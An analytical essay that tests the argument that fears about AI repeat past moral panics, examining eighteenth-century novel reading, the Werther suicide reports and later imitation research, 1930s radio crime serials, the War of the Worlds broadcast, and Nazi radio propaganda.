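# AI worries compared with past moral panics over novels, radio, video games and automation

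## The claim that fears about AI repeat old panics

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) range from cheating in schools and lost jobs to the extinction of humanity. One common reply is that people once feared novels, radio, comic books, video games and factory machines, that those fears came to little, and that the fear of AI will probably come to little as well. Sociologists call a surge of public concern about a supposed threat to society's values a moral panic when the concern is out of proportion to the harm. A technopanic is a moral panic about a new technology or medium. An alarm is any public warning that a technology will cause serious harm, whether or not the warning proves right.

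People who make the historical argument seldom set it out step by step. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. New technologies regularly provoke public alarm.
2. Most of those alarms were overblown: the harm never came, or was far smaller than the warnings claimed.
3. Alarm about AI resembles the earlier alarms in the respects that made them overblown.
4. Alarm about AI is therefore probably overblown too.

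The conclusion is only probable, as with any inference from past cases to a new one. A single technology that did the harm people feared would not refute the argument. A critic would have to show that well-founded fears are more common than the argument assumes, or that AI differs from the novel and the radio in a way that is relevant to harm.

### Who makes the argument

Much of the vocabulary comes from a law-review article about the internet, *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013). It defined a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. Thierer blamed such episodes largely on "threat inflation", a term from foreign-policy studies for attempts by elites to raise more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify.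 He described the typical warning as an argument that some action will lead to a frightening situation, so nobody should take that action. Using violent video games as an example, he listed ways this reasoning can fail. The evidence of a causal link may be weak, a violent child's family life may explain more than the games do, children differ, and even a real effect may call for something milder than a ban. These are good objections to a poor warning, whether or not people panicked about earlier technologies.

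In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* applied the comparison to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or music on request. Grady and Castro wrote the paper for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, and described a "Tech Panic Cycle" of four stages. In Trusting Beginnings, only inventors and specialists know the technology, and fear is low. In Rising Panic, critics, threatened industries, journalists and politicians amplify one another until fear reaches a "height of hysteria". In Deflating Fears, the public uses the tool and finds many of the warnings false. In Moving On, the critics turn to something newer. Grady and Castro traced printed books, recorded sound and film through these stages and placed generative AI in Rising Panic, still short of the peak.

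Grady and Castro base their case for the resemblance on traits that all these technologies share: many uses, new kinds of content, and a steep fall in the cost of producing it. Those traits fit worries about musicians' incomes or a flood of bad prose, but they fit less well with the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Grady and Castro counted that letter as part of the panic and called its more than 25,000 signatories alarmists, but the question in the letter about nonhuman minds that might replace people has little to do with cheap content.

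Grady and Castro answered the view that AI is an exception with the heading "This Time Is Not Different". The technology critic Tristan Harris had claimed that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared, but Grady and Castro pointed to old newspapers that blamed bicycles for insanity and bodily ailments. The example is good evidence that alarm about new technology is routine and that people forget this, but it doesn't show how often the alarm was right.

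The journalist Larry Magid makes a gentler version of the claim for a wider readership. Magid (2024), in *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics*, responded to the public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war by writing that "there's nothing new about negative scenarios around new technologies". His examples run from Socrates, who complained that writing would weaken memory, to the telephone, the Kodak camera and the steam train. In a longer companion piece, *They Built What?!*, Magid (2024) reduced the fears to seven recurring questions, about children, bodies, morals, privacy, mental faculties, jobs and relationships. Almost any important technology would raise several of these questions, so we can infer little about the answers from the fact that AI raises them again.

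Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly a leading scientist at Meta, made the point more bluntly at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, in 2026. He recalled that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had resisted the printing press, which went on to spread literacy. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said that anyone who wants to block AI as dangerous is "being a medieval obscurantist". LeCun also holds that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, offer no path to human-level intelligence. If he is right, there is reason to doubt the most extreme warnings, but the history of printing has no bearing on this technical claim.

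The same separation applies to jobs. In covering LeCun's criticism of chief executives who warn of mass job losses, *Fortune* (2026) reported that 77 percent of the class of 2025 found a position within three months of graduating, up from 63.3 percent a year earlier. These figures bear directly on the warnings, but they describe the recent past, while the warnings concern the future. *Fortune* also cited research by the AI developer Anthropic, which found that its AI could already, in theory, perform tasks in law, finance and management.

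### Two conclusions from the same history

These writers draw different conclusions. Some argue only that past panics are a reason to be wary of alarms and to ask for evidence before acting on them. Magid, for example, grants that generative AI has risks and wants readers to keep them in perspective. He admits that in four decades of writing about technology he has both overstated risks and missed important ones. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, applies the argument to legislation. It allows that new laws are sometimes sensible but holds that "more often, the instinct to legislate outruns its justification".

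In the strong form of the claim, people also dismiss the alarm about AI in particular. LeCun's remark is an example, and Grady and Castro come close to this position. They conceded that many people in the past had legitimate concerns, but they advised lawmakers to wait until the last stage of the cycle before making any rules aimed directly at generative AI.

That advice also gives politicians a way to discount public support for slowing AI down. If the public is in the Rising Panic stage, they can treat majority support for a slowdown as a symptom of panic and wait for it to pass. But observers can recognise the stages only in hindsight, because mounting concern looks much the same in the middle of a false alarm as in the early years of a well-founded one. The cycle also doesn't allow for well-founded alarm. Grady and Castro wrote of its final stage, "The tech apocalypse never arrives".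 If people are right to worry, a government that waits for their concern to fade may delay legislation for a very long time.

### What makes a panic a panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen set out the classic model of a moral panic in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), his study of the British reaction to the mods and the rockers, two rival youth groups. In the passage that Thierer quotes, a condition, episode, person or group comes to be "defined as a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media present it in stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians take moral positions, accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and people find ways of coping. Some panics then survive only in folklore, while others leave lasting changes in law and social policy. The model describes how a society reacts, so a society could go through every step in response to a real danger.

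Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, in *Moral Panics: The Social Construction of Deviance*, gave five markers by which to recognise a panic:

- Concern: people worry more than before about some behaviour or group, and the worry shows in polls, press coverage or campaigns.
- Hostility: they come to regard those responsible as enemies of respectable society.
- Consensus: a substantial part of society, though not necessarily a majority, agrees that the threat is real and serious.
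- Disproportion: the concern exceeds what the evidence of harm supports.
- Volatility: the concern flares up suddenly and may die down just as fast.

A researcher can use opinion polls and a newspaper archive to look for concern, hostility and consensus while an alarm is under way. Volatility becomes clear only later, when the worry has either subsided or persisted. Disproportion is harder to establish because it requires an estimate of the harm, and people disagree about how much harm a new technology will do. Anyone who calls the response to AI a panic is therefore also making a claim about how dangerous AI is, and needs independent evidence for it.

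Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, tried to identify panic about AI by its style. Their signs include quasi-religious language, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and silence about trade-offs. They add, fairly, that calling a fear a panic does not make the technology harmless. These signs can help a reader spot bad arguments, but a badly argued claim may still be true.

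### Why the panics keep coming back

Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, gives the fullest account of how these panics repeat in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). She named her model after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must roll the same boulder uphill for ever. It has four stages, and each explains a different part of the pattern.

In panic creation, fear gathers around a technology as it becomes popular. Orben's explanation is technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change and society can do little to steer it. She cites a survey in which 53 percent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. People who think this way readily blame the newest device for whatever problem is growing at the time. Orben notes that extravagant hopes for a technology rest on the same belief.

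The stage of political outsourcing explains why politicians take up the fear and why research on it gets funded. Politicians who attack a new medium look like defenders of children, and can draw attention away from harder problems such as inequality. They then leave it to scientists to find answers, and the scientists gain funding and prestige from the work.

Orben calls the third stage wheel reinvention, and it explains why all this research has not settled the matter. The field has no shared theory that would help researchers apply results from one technology to the next. They first treat a new device as a single thing with a single effect on all children. Later they distinguish between kinds of users and content, and later still they consider that a child's state of mind may also shape what the child watches or plays. Then a newer device arrives, and they start again with the crude question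 of its overall effect on children.

The last stage is no progress and new panic, in which research comes too slowly to guide policy and public attention moves elsewhere. In Orben's account, the worries about radio, comic books, television and video games faded because society moved on to the next worry, not because evidence calmed them. If an alarm faded, that is therefore only weak evidence that it was false, since people may have grown used to the harm or stopped regarding it as one.

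In *the doomers were right* (2025), the blogger algon33 argues that some past warnings came true. People who warned that easier divorce and less shame around it would raise the divorce rate were right, but most people's feelings about the result later changed. Divorce is not a technology, and the essay picks its cases to suit its thesis. Still, the example is useful because it shows that a forecast can come true while later generations reject the values that made it sound like a warning.

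Orben's advice to policymakers also conflicts with that of Grady and Castro, although both start from the idea of a recurring cycle. She rejects blanket precaution as extreme because it neglects the benefits of new technology. But she follows the technology theorist David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are apparent, society has built itself around it and control has become slow and expensive. Orben wants experts to recommend policy early, on incomplete evidence, and then monitor and correct it. She expects seriously harmful technologies to appear eventually and wants institutions that can catch them.

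### Reference classes and kinds of alarm

People who judge fears about AI by how old panics turned out are using a general method. They assign a new case to a set of past cases, called a reference class, to judge how it will probably turn out. The base rate is the share of cases in that class that turned out a given way.

Suppose a smoke detector has gone off 40 times, only once for a fire. The base rate of fire is 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, and a family that hears the detector while someone is frying onions will sensibly open a window. Now suppose 38 of the alarms came during cooking and the other two at night, and one of the night alarms was for the fire. For an alarm at three in the morning, the family could use the base rate for all alarms, 2.5 percent, or the rate for night alarms, 50 percent. The night alarms are more like the case at hand, but two cases are very few to go on. Comparing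 AI with past cases involves the same choice of reference class. The class might be new media, labour-saving machines, hazardous industrial products or all new technologies, and the base rate may well differ between them.

The count also depends on how one classifies past warnings, and sorting them into right and wrong is too coarse. A false alarm is a warning of harm that did not occur and would not have occurred even without countermeasures, such as the nineteenth-century fear that the motion of trains would drive passengers mad. A missed alarm is a sound warning that people ignored or dismissed until the harm was done, as happened with lead in petrol. Averted harm is harm that people prevented by acting on a warning.

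False alarms and averted harms look alike afterwards, because in both cases nothing much happened. The millennium bug shows how easily a writer can confuse them. Many older computer systems stored years as two digits, so people feared widespread failures on 1 January 2000. Magid's newspaper column lists this among the fears of the past and reports only that nothing horrible happened at midnight. In the longer version, he adds that engineers had fixed the vast majority of systems beforehand, perhaps because of the publicity. Magid also thinks most unrepaired machines would merely have shown the wrong date, so by his account the episode was partly a false alarm and partly an averted harm.

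Grady and Castro present American musicians' fear of recorded music as a panic that faded, but they also report that the musicians' union banned its members from recording in 1942 and lifted the ban in return for royalties. The union's action recovered some of the income that musicians had feared losing. Grady and Castro acknowledge that society and markets often adapted to reduce the risks. The more often this happened, the weaker a mild outcome is as evidence that the original warning was mistaken.

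Deciding which of these kinds an alarm belongs to requires knowing what people predicted, in terms definite enough to check, and what happened, including anything done in response to the warning. It also requires knowing who gave the warning, whether they had relevant knowledge or something to gain, and what evidence they relied on at the time, as opposed to evidence that emerged later.

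## Novel reading in the eighteenth century

Novel reading became a popular pastime in England in the second half of the eighteenth century. *The Novel-Reading Panic in 18th Century in England* (Vogrinčič, 2008) cites counts of 95 new novels in Britain and Ireland in the 1730s, 292 in the 1760s and 701 in the 1790s. Many people still could not afford books, but by the last third of the century pirated editions, serials and circulating libraries had brought novels within reach of almost everyone above the lower class. The volumes were small, and people read them in coaches, at meals and at the hairdresser's.

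The romances that preceded novels told of aristocratic heroes in remote times and places. Novels instead described ordinary people in familiar settings, in simple prose and often through letters or a diary, so readers could easily imagine themselves in the story. Many critics thought this realism made novels more dangerous than romances, because readers might take a believable account of unlikely events as a guide to life.

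Historians of the book call the change in reading habits the *Leserevolution*, German for "reading revolution". According to Purple Motes' *novel content creation* (2007), people had once read a single book, usually the Bible, carefully and many times over, but now they read one new novel after another. German critics called the new habit *Lesesucht*, or reading addiction. The sociologist Frank Furedi lists other names for it in History Today's *The Media's First Moral Panic*, including reading rage, reading fever and reading lust.

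### What critics said novels would do

Critics complained that novels would give readers false ideas of love and life, and that readers would then imitate the characters. They also complained that the habit of reading novels wasted time and damaged the eyes and posture. Some warned that reading in bed by candlelight would set houses on fire.

The essayist Samuel Johnson described the readers of realistic fiction in *The Rambler* no. 4 (1750) as "the young, the ignorant and the idle". He wanted novels to instruct these readers by showing them an ideal version of the world. The preacher James Fordyce wrote in his *Sermons to Young Women* (1765) that any woman who could bear to read certain novels "must in her soul be a prostitute", though he admitted in the same passage that he had not read them.

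Critics mostly offered stories about individual women as evidence. In 1771 *The Weekly Magazine* told of "the lovely Flavia", who left a faithful lover and ended up in London in a tawdry silk gown. The hostess and writer Elizabeth Montagu blamed novels when an acquaintance, Miss Hunter, ran away to Holland with the married Earl of Pembroke. *The Female Mentor* (1793) described a sensible lady who turned down one suitor after another because none of them matched the hero of Samuel Richardson's *Charles Grandison*. Critics could therefore blame novels both when a woman eloped and when she never married, which would have made examples easy to find.

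Critics also disagreed about which novels were harmful. Fordyce made an exception for Richardson's *Clarissa*, while the essayist Vicesimus Knox warned readers in 1778 against the same author's *Pamela* and recommended *Robinson Crusoe*. Vogrinčič notes that some novelists used the alarm to attack rival schools of fiction, and others wrote novels about the dangers of novel reading, as Charlotte Lennox did in *The Female Quixote* (1752).

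### What happened in England

People went on reading novels, though some hid them or read them under false covers, and many claimed never to read them. Publishers kept increasing their output. In 1789 a correspondent of *The Gentleman's Magazine* proposed a tax on novels, and Knox had earlier discussed what young people might read if novels were prohibited. Neither a tax nor a prohibition became law, so this case cannot be classified as one in which legislation prevented the harm that critics had predicted.

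Vogrinčič considers the fear disproportionate. She argues that nobody ever proved the harmful effects, and that no disaster followed even after the number of novels and readers had grown considerably. If novels had been as powerful as critics believed, "women would be eloping in hordes". She acknowledges that she has no figures, so her argument weakens the broader claims, such as one essayist's verdict in 1796 that "the depravity is universal", but doesn't settle whether a novel ever contributed to a particular elopement. Still, the critics predicted widespread harm and never produced evidence of it beyond anecdotes.

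Volatility fits the opposition to novels least well of the five markers of a moral panic. Historians place the most intense opposition somewhere between 1750 and 1835, and Vogrinčič suggests that "moral concern" might be a better name for something that lasted so long. According to *This Pestiferous Reading*, a study of the social basis of the hostility in Britain, disapproval began to ease only when Walter Scott's novels succeeded commercially and critically in the early nineteenth century.

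### Werther and the reported suicides

The most serious accusation against any novel of the period was that Johann Wolfgang von Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, published in Leipzig in 1774, led readers to suicide. Its hero kills himself after Lotte, the woman he loves, marries another man. The book was a sensation across Europe, and young men dressed like Werther in a blue coat and yellow waistcoat. Reports spread that some readers had killed themselves too.

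Leipzig banned *Werther* in 1775. Pessimists Archive's *The 1774 Novel Blamed for Youth Suicide* recounts that the city also banned the Werther costume. Authorities in Italy and Denmark prohibited the novel too. Furedi writes, in an essay passage reproduced on the blog ventosueste (2016), that the 1775 ban stayed in force until 1825.

Alarm about Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* began within months of its publication, before there was much to report. In November 1774, a writer in the German newspaper *Reichspostreuter* wished that Goethe had never written the book and trembled at what might follow from it. People later connected some deaths with the novel. In 1777, newspapers reported that a lovesick boy of 17 in Kiel had killed himself, leaving the book on his table and a note asking for a burial like Werther's. The book and note are good evidence that he had Werther in mind, but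 they can't show whether he would have lived if he had never read the novel.

Evidence of a wave of such deaths is much weaker. Digitised newspapers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland contain only about a dozen articles, published between 1777 and 1922, that tie particular suicides to *Werther*. Articles that simply assert an epidemic are far more common, and some of the strongest claims appeared long afterwards. In 1898 a writer in the *Grazer Volksblatt*, an Austrian paper, claimed that the novel had caused "thousands" of suicides. Scrutiny has not supported one well-known case, in which a young woman was said to have jumped from a church tower in Munich because of the book.

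Witnesses from the time contradict each other. In his memoirs, forty years after the novel's publication, Goethe recalled that friends of his had thought they must turn poetry into reality and shoot themselves, and that this idea had spread from a few people to the general public. But a 1783 account of Leipzig said that people had expected many young suicides every year and that nobody had yet shot himself for his Lotte. The death in Kiel proves its author wrong if he meant all of Germany.

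Furedi finds a "striking absence of empirical evidence" in the warnings and concludes that the stories of a suicide epidemic were fiction. This is a little too confident. The *Reichspostreuter* announced in 1777 that it knew of worse cases and was withholding them to spare the families, so the small number of reports may partly reflect editors' restraint. There are also no reliable suicide figures for the period, so nobody can check whether the total rose. A small cluster of imitative suicides remains possible, but there has never been adequate evidence of a large epidemic.

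### Testing whether suicide is imitated

Two centuries after *Werther* appeared, researchers had the statistics to test the general idea behind the alarm, that a widely told story of a suicide can lead others to kill themselves. The American sociologist David Phillips named this the "Werther effect". In *The influence of suggestion on suicide*, Phillips (1974) acknowledged that nobody had ever established that readers imitated Werther on any scale, and he studied newspapers instead.

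Phillips collected the suicides reported on the front page of *The New York Times* between 1947 and 1967 and compared them with monthly U.S. suicide counts. To estimate how many suicides to expect in a month without such a story, he averaged the counts for the same month in the year before and the year after. One story concerned Daniel Burros, a Ku Klux Klan leader who killed himself in November 1965 after the press revealed that he was Jewish. There were 1,639 suicides in November 1964 and 1,665 in November 1966, an average of 1,652. November 1965 had 1,710, which was 58 more than expected.

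Suicides rose above the expected number after 26 of the 33 stories and fell below it after the other seven. If the stories had made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand times. In the month of a story and the month after it, there were on average about 58 more suicides than expected.

Because a single month's excess could easily be chance, and the general pattern could have another cause, Phillips looked for further signs of imitation. Suicides did not rise in the month before a story appeared, and the increases were larger when New York's *Daily News* kept a story on its front page for more days. Suicides rose after only five of eight presidents' deaths, a result consistent with chance, which counts against public grief as the explanation. His method removes seasonal differences and steady trends, but not the effect of a short recession that happened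 to coincide with a story.

Later researchers had more data and better methods. In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (*BMJ*, 2020), Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues combined the results of 20 studies in their main analyses. Each study compared suicides before and after media reports of real deaths, with follow-up of at most two months. They reported the results as rate ratios, in which 1 means no change and 1.13 means 13 percent more suicides than expected.

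| Type of reporting | Studies | Outcome | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide of a celebrity | 14 | All suicides | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) |
| Suicide of a celebrity, with the method reported | 11 | Suicides by the same method | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) |
| Suicide in general | 5 | All suicides, for each additional article | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) |

The celebrity figures support the idea of imitation, especially since the increase is larger for the method the reports described. The figure for general reporting is too close to 1 to show an effect. It measures the change for a single extra article, usually over one day, so we can't compare its size directly with a 13 percent rise over about four weeks. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also found that results varied widely between studies, and that studies showing an effect may have been more likely to be published.

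*The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) used daily South Korean data from 2005 to 2018 and found that suicides rose by an average of 16.4 percent within a day of reports of a celebrity's suicide. The effect was stronger among women, younger people and people of the same sex as the celebrity.

None of this research covers novels, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues deliberately left fiction out. The evidence on fiction is mixed. In *The werther effect revisited*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) found that changes in how often American nonfiction books mentioned suicide between 1950 and 2000 helped to predict later changes in the suicide rate, while mentions in fiction did not. Similarly, *Coverage that Kills*, in The Wilson Quarterly, summarises work on local news that attributed nearly all of the increase in suicides to newspapers and local news programmes and none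 to films and soap operas.

Some evidence does link fiction to suicide attempts, however. *The impact of suicide in television movies* (*The New England Journal of Medicine*, 1986) examined four fictional films broadcast in the New York area in 1984 and 1985. The average number of suicide attempts by teenagers rose from 14 in the two weeks before a broadcast to 22 in the two weeks after. Four films are a small sample, but the result makes it hard to dismiss the influence of fiction altogether.

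The critics of *Werther* were therefore right that people sometimes imitate a suicide they have heard about, though they could not have known this from the evidence they had. This doesn't establish that *Werther* caused a wave of deaths. One could argue that Werther was famous enough that the figures for modern celebrities apply to him, but nobody can test that now. This research doesn't support the case against novels in general, since most of the supposed harms had nothing to do with suicide.

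The modern findings also support a much narrower remedy than a ban. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues recommend guidelines for responsible reporting, particularly of celebrity deaths. Under such guidelines, journalists should not glorify a suicide or discuss the method, and should say where people can find help.

### Who was reading, and what they might want

Much of the writing against novels objected more to who was reading them than to any harm they did to readers. An essayist in *The Sylph*, an English periodical, complained in 1796 that novels had descended from the mistresses of nobles to "the mistresses of snuff-shops". He described real neglect by mothers who wept over a heroine while their children cried for bread. But he was just as offended by a kitchen maid with a dishcloth in one hand and a novel in the other, though her employer stood to lose only a few minutes' work. In the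 same decade James Lackington, a bookseller with a commercial interest in wider reading, described much the same change but celebrated that even poor country people now read *Tom Jones*.

Vogrinčič interprets the alarm as a reaction to wider social change. The upper ranks feared that books would make the poor aware of unjust conditions and eager to change them. They were also uneasy about the changing position of women and new ideas of love and marriage. Furedi similarly argues in *Moral Panic and Reading* that the anxiety was about a threat to moral authority rather than any particular issue. Orben notes more generally that moral panics tend to centre on people outside the most powerful groups, such as women and children, while the critics seem immune to the danger themselves. Vogrinčič admits that there is little direct proof that most novel readers were women, although she expects this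 belief to turn out broadly correct.

These are interpretations of motive, and a critic with snobbish motives may still make an accurate forecast. Asking which complaints could have been checked is more useful. Somebody could in principle have counted elopements, cases of damaged eyesight, house fires and suicides, though the critics did not. Counting could not have settled whether reading on a sofa was indecent or whether shopkeepers had poor taste.

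A contributor to *The Critical Review* warned in 1765 that novels taught young people to believe everything must give way to love, a belief that experience of the world would show them was mistaken. Novels may have encouraged people to expect love in marriage, but later generations no longer considered that expectation harmful.

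## Radio in the 1930s

Radio reached American homes much faster than novels had reached English ones. Americans owned 1.5 million sets in 1923, 17 million in 1932 and 44 million in 1940, according to figures Orben takes from a history by Paul Dennis. By 1936 about nine in ten New York households had a radio, and children in those homes listened for one to three hours a day.

People had separate worries about radio, and these turned out very differently. Parents thought crime serials were damaging their children. Newspapers warned that a realistic drama could panic listeners, and other critics feared that demagogues would use radio to win votes and stir up hatred.

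### Children and crime serials

Parents found radio harder to control than novels because it played to the whole household. In 1935 Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, complained that "no locks will keep this intruder out". Time reported that a group of mothers in Scarsdale, New York, had declared that the programmes of the day "shatter nerves, stimulate emotions of horror, and teach bad grammar". The mothers and their children, aged 8 to 13, voted on the evening's broadcasts and disagreed about most of them, because the children wanted thrillers.

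In *Chills and thrills*, Dennis reviewed the popular and scientific periodicals of the 1930s and 1940s and found that the radio thriller was one of the most publicised controversies about the medium. Experts relied heavily on psychoanalytic ideas about emotion and catharsis, the release of feeling through a story. A few researchers collected data. For a doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago, John DeBoer questioned 738 schoolchildren, had 486 observed as they listened, and attached 148 to a modified lie detector that recorded their breathing, pulse and blood pressure. Time's *Radio* reported that children often had violent physical reactions. But a racing pulse during a murder scene shows only that the scene was exciting, not that it did the lasting damage mothers worried about.

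Mary Preston, a paediatrician in San Francisco, made the most alarming claims. *Children's Reactions to Movie Horrors and Radio Crime* (Preston, 1941) described 200 children aged 6 to 16, 120 boys and 80 girls, all "normal physically and mentally". Preston gave each child an "emotional inventory", a set of questions meant to detect maladjustment, and took a full history from a parent. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime and horror on the radio and in films, and that many consumed it "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The children who consumed more were also more nervous and fearful, slept and ate worse, and were in poorer general health.

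The study could not show that the programmes caused any of this. Preston recorded the children's habits and symptoms at the same time, so she could not tell which came first. An anxious child who sleeps badly may well turn to thrillers. An unhappy home could also make a child both frightened and likely to spend long evenings by the radio. Preston wrote that a secure home and success at school offset the harm. To separate these explanations, she would have needed to follow children over time, or to change what some of them heard and compare them with the rest.

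A definition of severe addiction that more than half of a group of normal children meet also probably counts ordinary enthusiasm as addiction. Preston had begun the work because she had been startled many times by how much films and radio terrified children. A researcher who expects harm can easily read it into answers about nerves and bad dreams.

People who dismissed the danger had no better evidence than those who warned of it. After a judge in Queensland blamed radio thrillers for their effect on the young, the director of the Australian Institute of Psychology, Dr Martin, replied that such serials did not do "the slightest harm to the average healthy youngster". *Horrors Appeal To Small Boys* reported in 1939 that he based this partly on having read many cheap adventure stories as a boy. He conceded that a thriller might affect an occasional disturbed listener.

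Orben observes that concern about radio and the young has practically disappeared, and that many parents would now be delighted if their children swapped their phones for radio plays. That change proves little by itself, but Preston's claim of mass addiction was large enough to check against what happened later, and it was a false alarm. If most children of the 1930s had suffered from a severe addiction that ruined their health, the effects should have been obvious as they grew up, but no such epidemic appeared. Some children probably did lie awake after a mystery story, but that is a far smaller harm.

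At least some of those involved recognised the pattern. In 1935, the year she complained about locks, Gruenberg also noted that films, the car, the telephone, comic strips and cheap paperbacks had each caught parents "unprepared, frightened, resentful, and helpless". A colleague at her association, Frank (1949), later predicted that families would learn to use the newer media "as we have learned to use books".

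### The War of the Worlds

On 30 October 1938, the CBS network broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds*. Much of it was presented as news bulletins about Martians landing at Grover's Mill, New Jersey. The next morning's *New York Times* ran the headline "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact" and described a "wave of mass hysteria", in a report reproduced by Snopes. The trade journal *Editor and Publisher* warned that radio had not yet proved itself competent to deliver news.

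In *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), which became a standard text in social psychology, the psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that the broadcast had frightened about a million people. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow disputed this figure in a 2013 article for Slate. Cantril had relied on a poll taken six weeks after the broadcast, after newspapers had widely reported the panic, and he admitted that it gave an audience more than twice as large as any other known measure. He defended the poll because it reached small towns and homes without telephones, which the ratings agencies often missed. That is a fair reason to distrust the ratings, but it doesn't remove the effect of six weeks of publicity on people's memories.

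Cantril also counted listeners as frightened if they said the programme had "disturbed" or "excited" them, as good radio drama did every week. Only some of the million people he counted can have believed in an invasion, and fewer still would have acted on that belief.

One survey was done on the night of the broadcast, when the ratings service C. E. Hooper telephoned 5,000 households and asked what they were listening to. Only 2 percent said the Welles programme, a play or something similar on CBS, and none said a news broadcast. Most of the audience was listening to a popular ventriloquist on another network. If 2 percent of the country's 130 million people had been listening to the play, its audience would have been about 2.6 million, and Cantril's figure of one million frightened people would be more than a third of them. The comparison is rough, because households without telephones may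 have listened more and some people tuned in late. The sample also included only about 100 households that were listening to the play, too few to rule out that a small share of its audience was fooled.

The other evidence of panic is just as weak. Cantril's own researchers checked a rumour that a Newark hospital had treated several people for shock and found it was untrue. They then asked six New York City hospitals, and none had a record of anyone brought in specifically because of the broadcast. Newspapers never verified a suicide. A woman sued CBS for $50,000 over "nervous shock", but her case was dismissed.

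The historian A. Brad Schwartz read 1,974 surviving letters about the broadcast, many of them in a collection of Welles's papers that researchers had largely ignored. Six of the writers said they had fled their homes and at least another 13 had been ready to, according to *Fake News and False Memories*, Socolow's review of Schwartz's book in Reason. People who had run into the street may have been too embarrassed to write, so the letters probably understate the number. In *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* (2018), Pooley and Socolow put the national total at fewer than 50, on what they call a generous reading.

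Schwartz gives listeners' fear a little more weight than Pooley and Socolow do. They wrote in 2013 that almost nobody was fooled, whereas Schwartz told Michigan Public (2015) that "the hysteria existed but it was smaller than people tend to think". In an interview with Princeton University (2018), he said that many frightened listeners had imagined a Nazi attack or the biblical apocalypse rather than Martians, and that some of the most extreme reactions came from people who had tuned in after a friend or relative told them about the show.

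Pooley and Socolow also differ from Schwartz on why the newspapers got the story wrong. Pooley and Socolow argue that radio had taken advertising from the press during the Depression, which gave editors a reason to portray it as irresponsible. Schwartz, in Smithsonian magazine's *The Infamous “War of the Worlds” Radio Broadcast Was a Magnificent Fluke*, describes how anxious calls to the police, radio stations and newspaper offices convinced many journalists that the whole country was in uproar. These explanations can both be true, since journalists who hear only from frightened people will overestimate the fright, and a grudge against radio would have made editors less inclined to check.

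Reporters could misinterpret even a real crowd. Accounts of the evening mention a traffic jam at Grover's Mill, supposedly caused by residents trying to escape. Schwartz found more credible reports that people, including two Princeton professors, were driving towards the village because they had heard that a meteor had landed there.

The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission obtained an informal promise from the networks not to use fictional news flashes again, and the commission issued no new rules. Such a narrow promise can hardly explain why radio never caused a national panic afterwards. The press's claims about radio's power over a gullible public were mostly false, and the main evidence for them was a panic that the press itself had exaggerated.

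Many people still believe that the 1938 broadcast of *War of the Worlds* caused a mass panic. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Professor Hadley Cantril Studied Hysteria After ‘War of the Worlds’* repeats that it convinced at least a million Americans that Martians were attacking. Histories of panic can exaggerate too, so arguments based on them can mislead. In Big Think's *Halloween’s Media Myth*, the historian W. Joseph Campbell says that the newspaper reports of 1938 were "largely anecdotal" and emphasised breadth over depth. Popular lists of technopanics often rely on anecdotes too. Maclean's, for example, illustrates the fear of radio with one magazine's 1936 complaint about homework and nightmares. One complaint can't show that the public was worried, and a historian who collects only the most excitable remarks will make earlier generations look more foolish than they were.

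### Propaganda

Most people who wrote letters about the Martian broadcast had not been frightened by the play. Schwartz found that the vast majority were alarmed by what the reported panic said about their country, and many feared that democracy could not survive if the mass media could lie so convincingly. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American group that taught the public to recognise propaganda, wanted to turn research on the broadcast into school material. Cantril had been the first chairman of its board. According to *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013), he told the foundation that funded his study that the panic was an "almost unparalleled source of data" for educators concerned about propaganda.

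The reported panic was poor evidence for this fear, since so few people had believed the play. Nazi Germany, where the government was already using radio for propaganda, offered better evidence, but nobody in the 1930s could measure how much difference the broadcasts made, because people choose what they listen to. If Nazi supporters bought more radios, districts with many radios would have voted for the Nazis even if the broadcasts had persuaded nobody.

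Economists have since estimated the effects of radio broadcasts by comparing towns with good and bad reception that are otherwise alike. Reception depends partly on a town's distance from the transmitter and the hills between them, which have little to do with its politics, so researchers can attribute the remaining differences to the broadcasts. This shows the effect on whole districts, but not which individuals listened.

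*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas of Germany with different access to radio. While the democratic Weimar government controlled political news on the radio, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with radio access. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the broadcasts turned pro-Nazi, and radio helped the Nazis in the campaign for the last competitive election that March. Under the dictatorship, radio propaganda brought in new party members and led ordinary citizens to commit anti-Semitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. The propaganda was most effective where anti-Semitism had long been strong, and it backfired where anti-Semitism had historically been weak.

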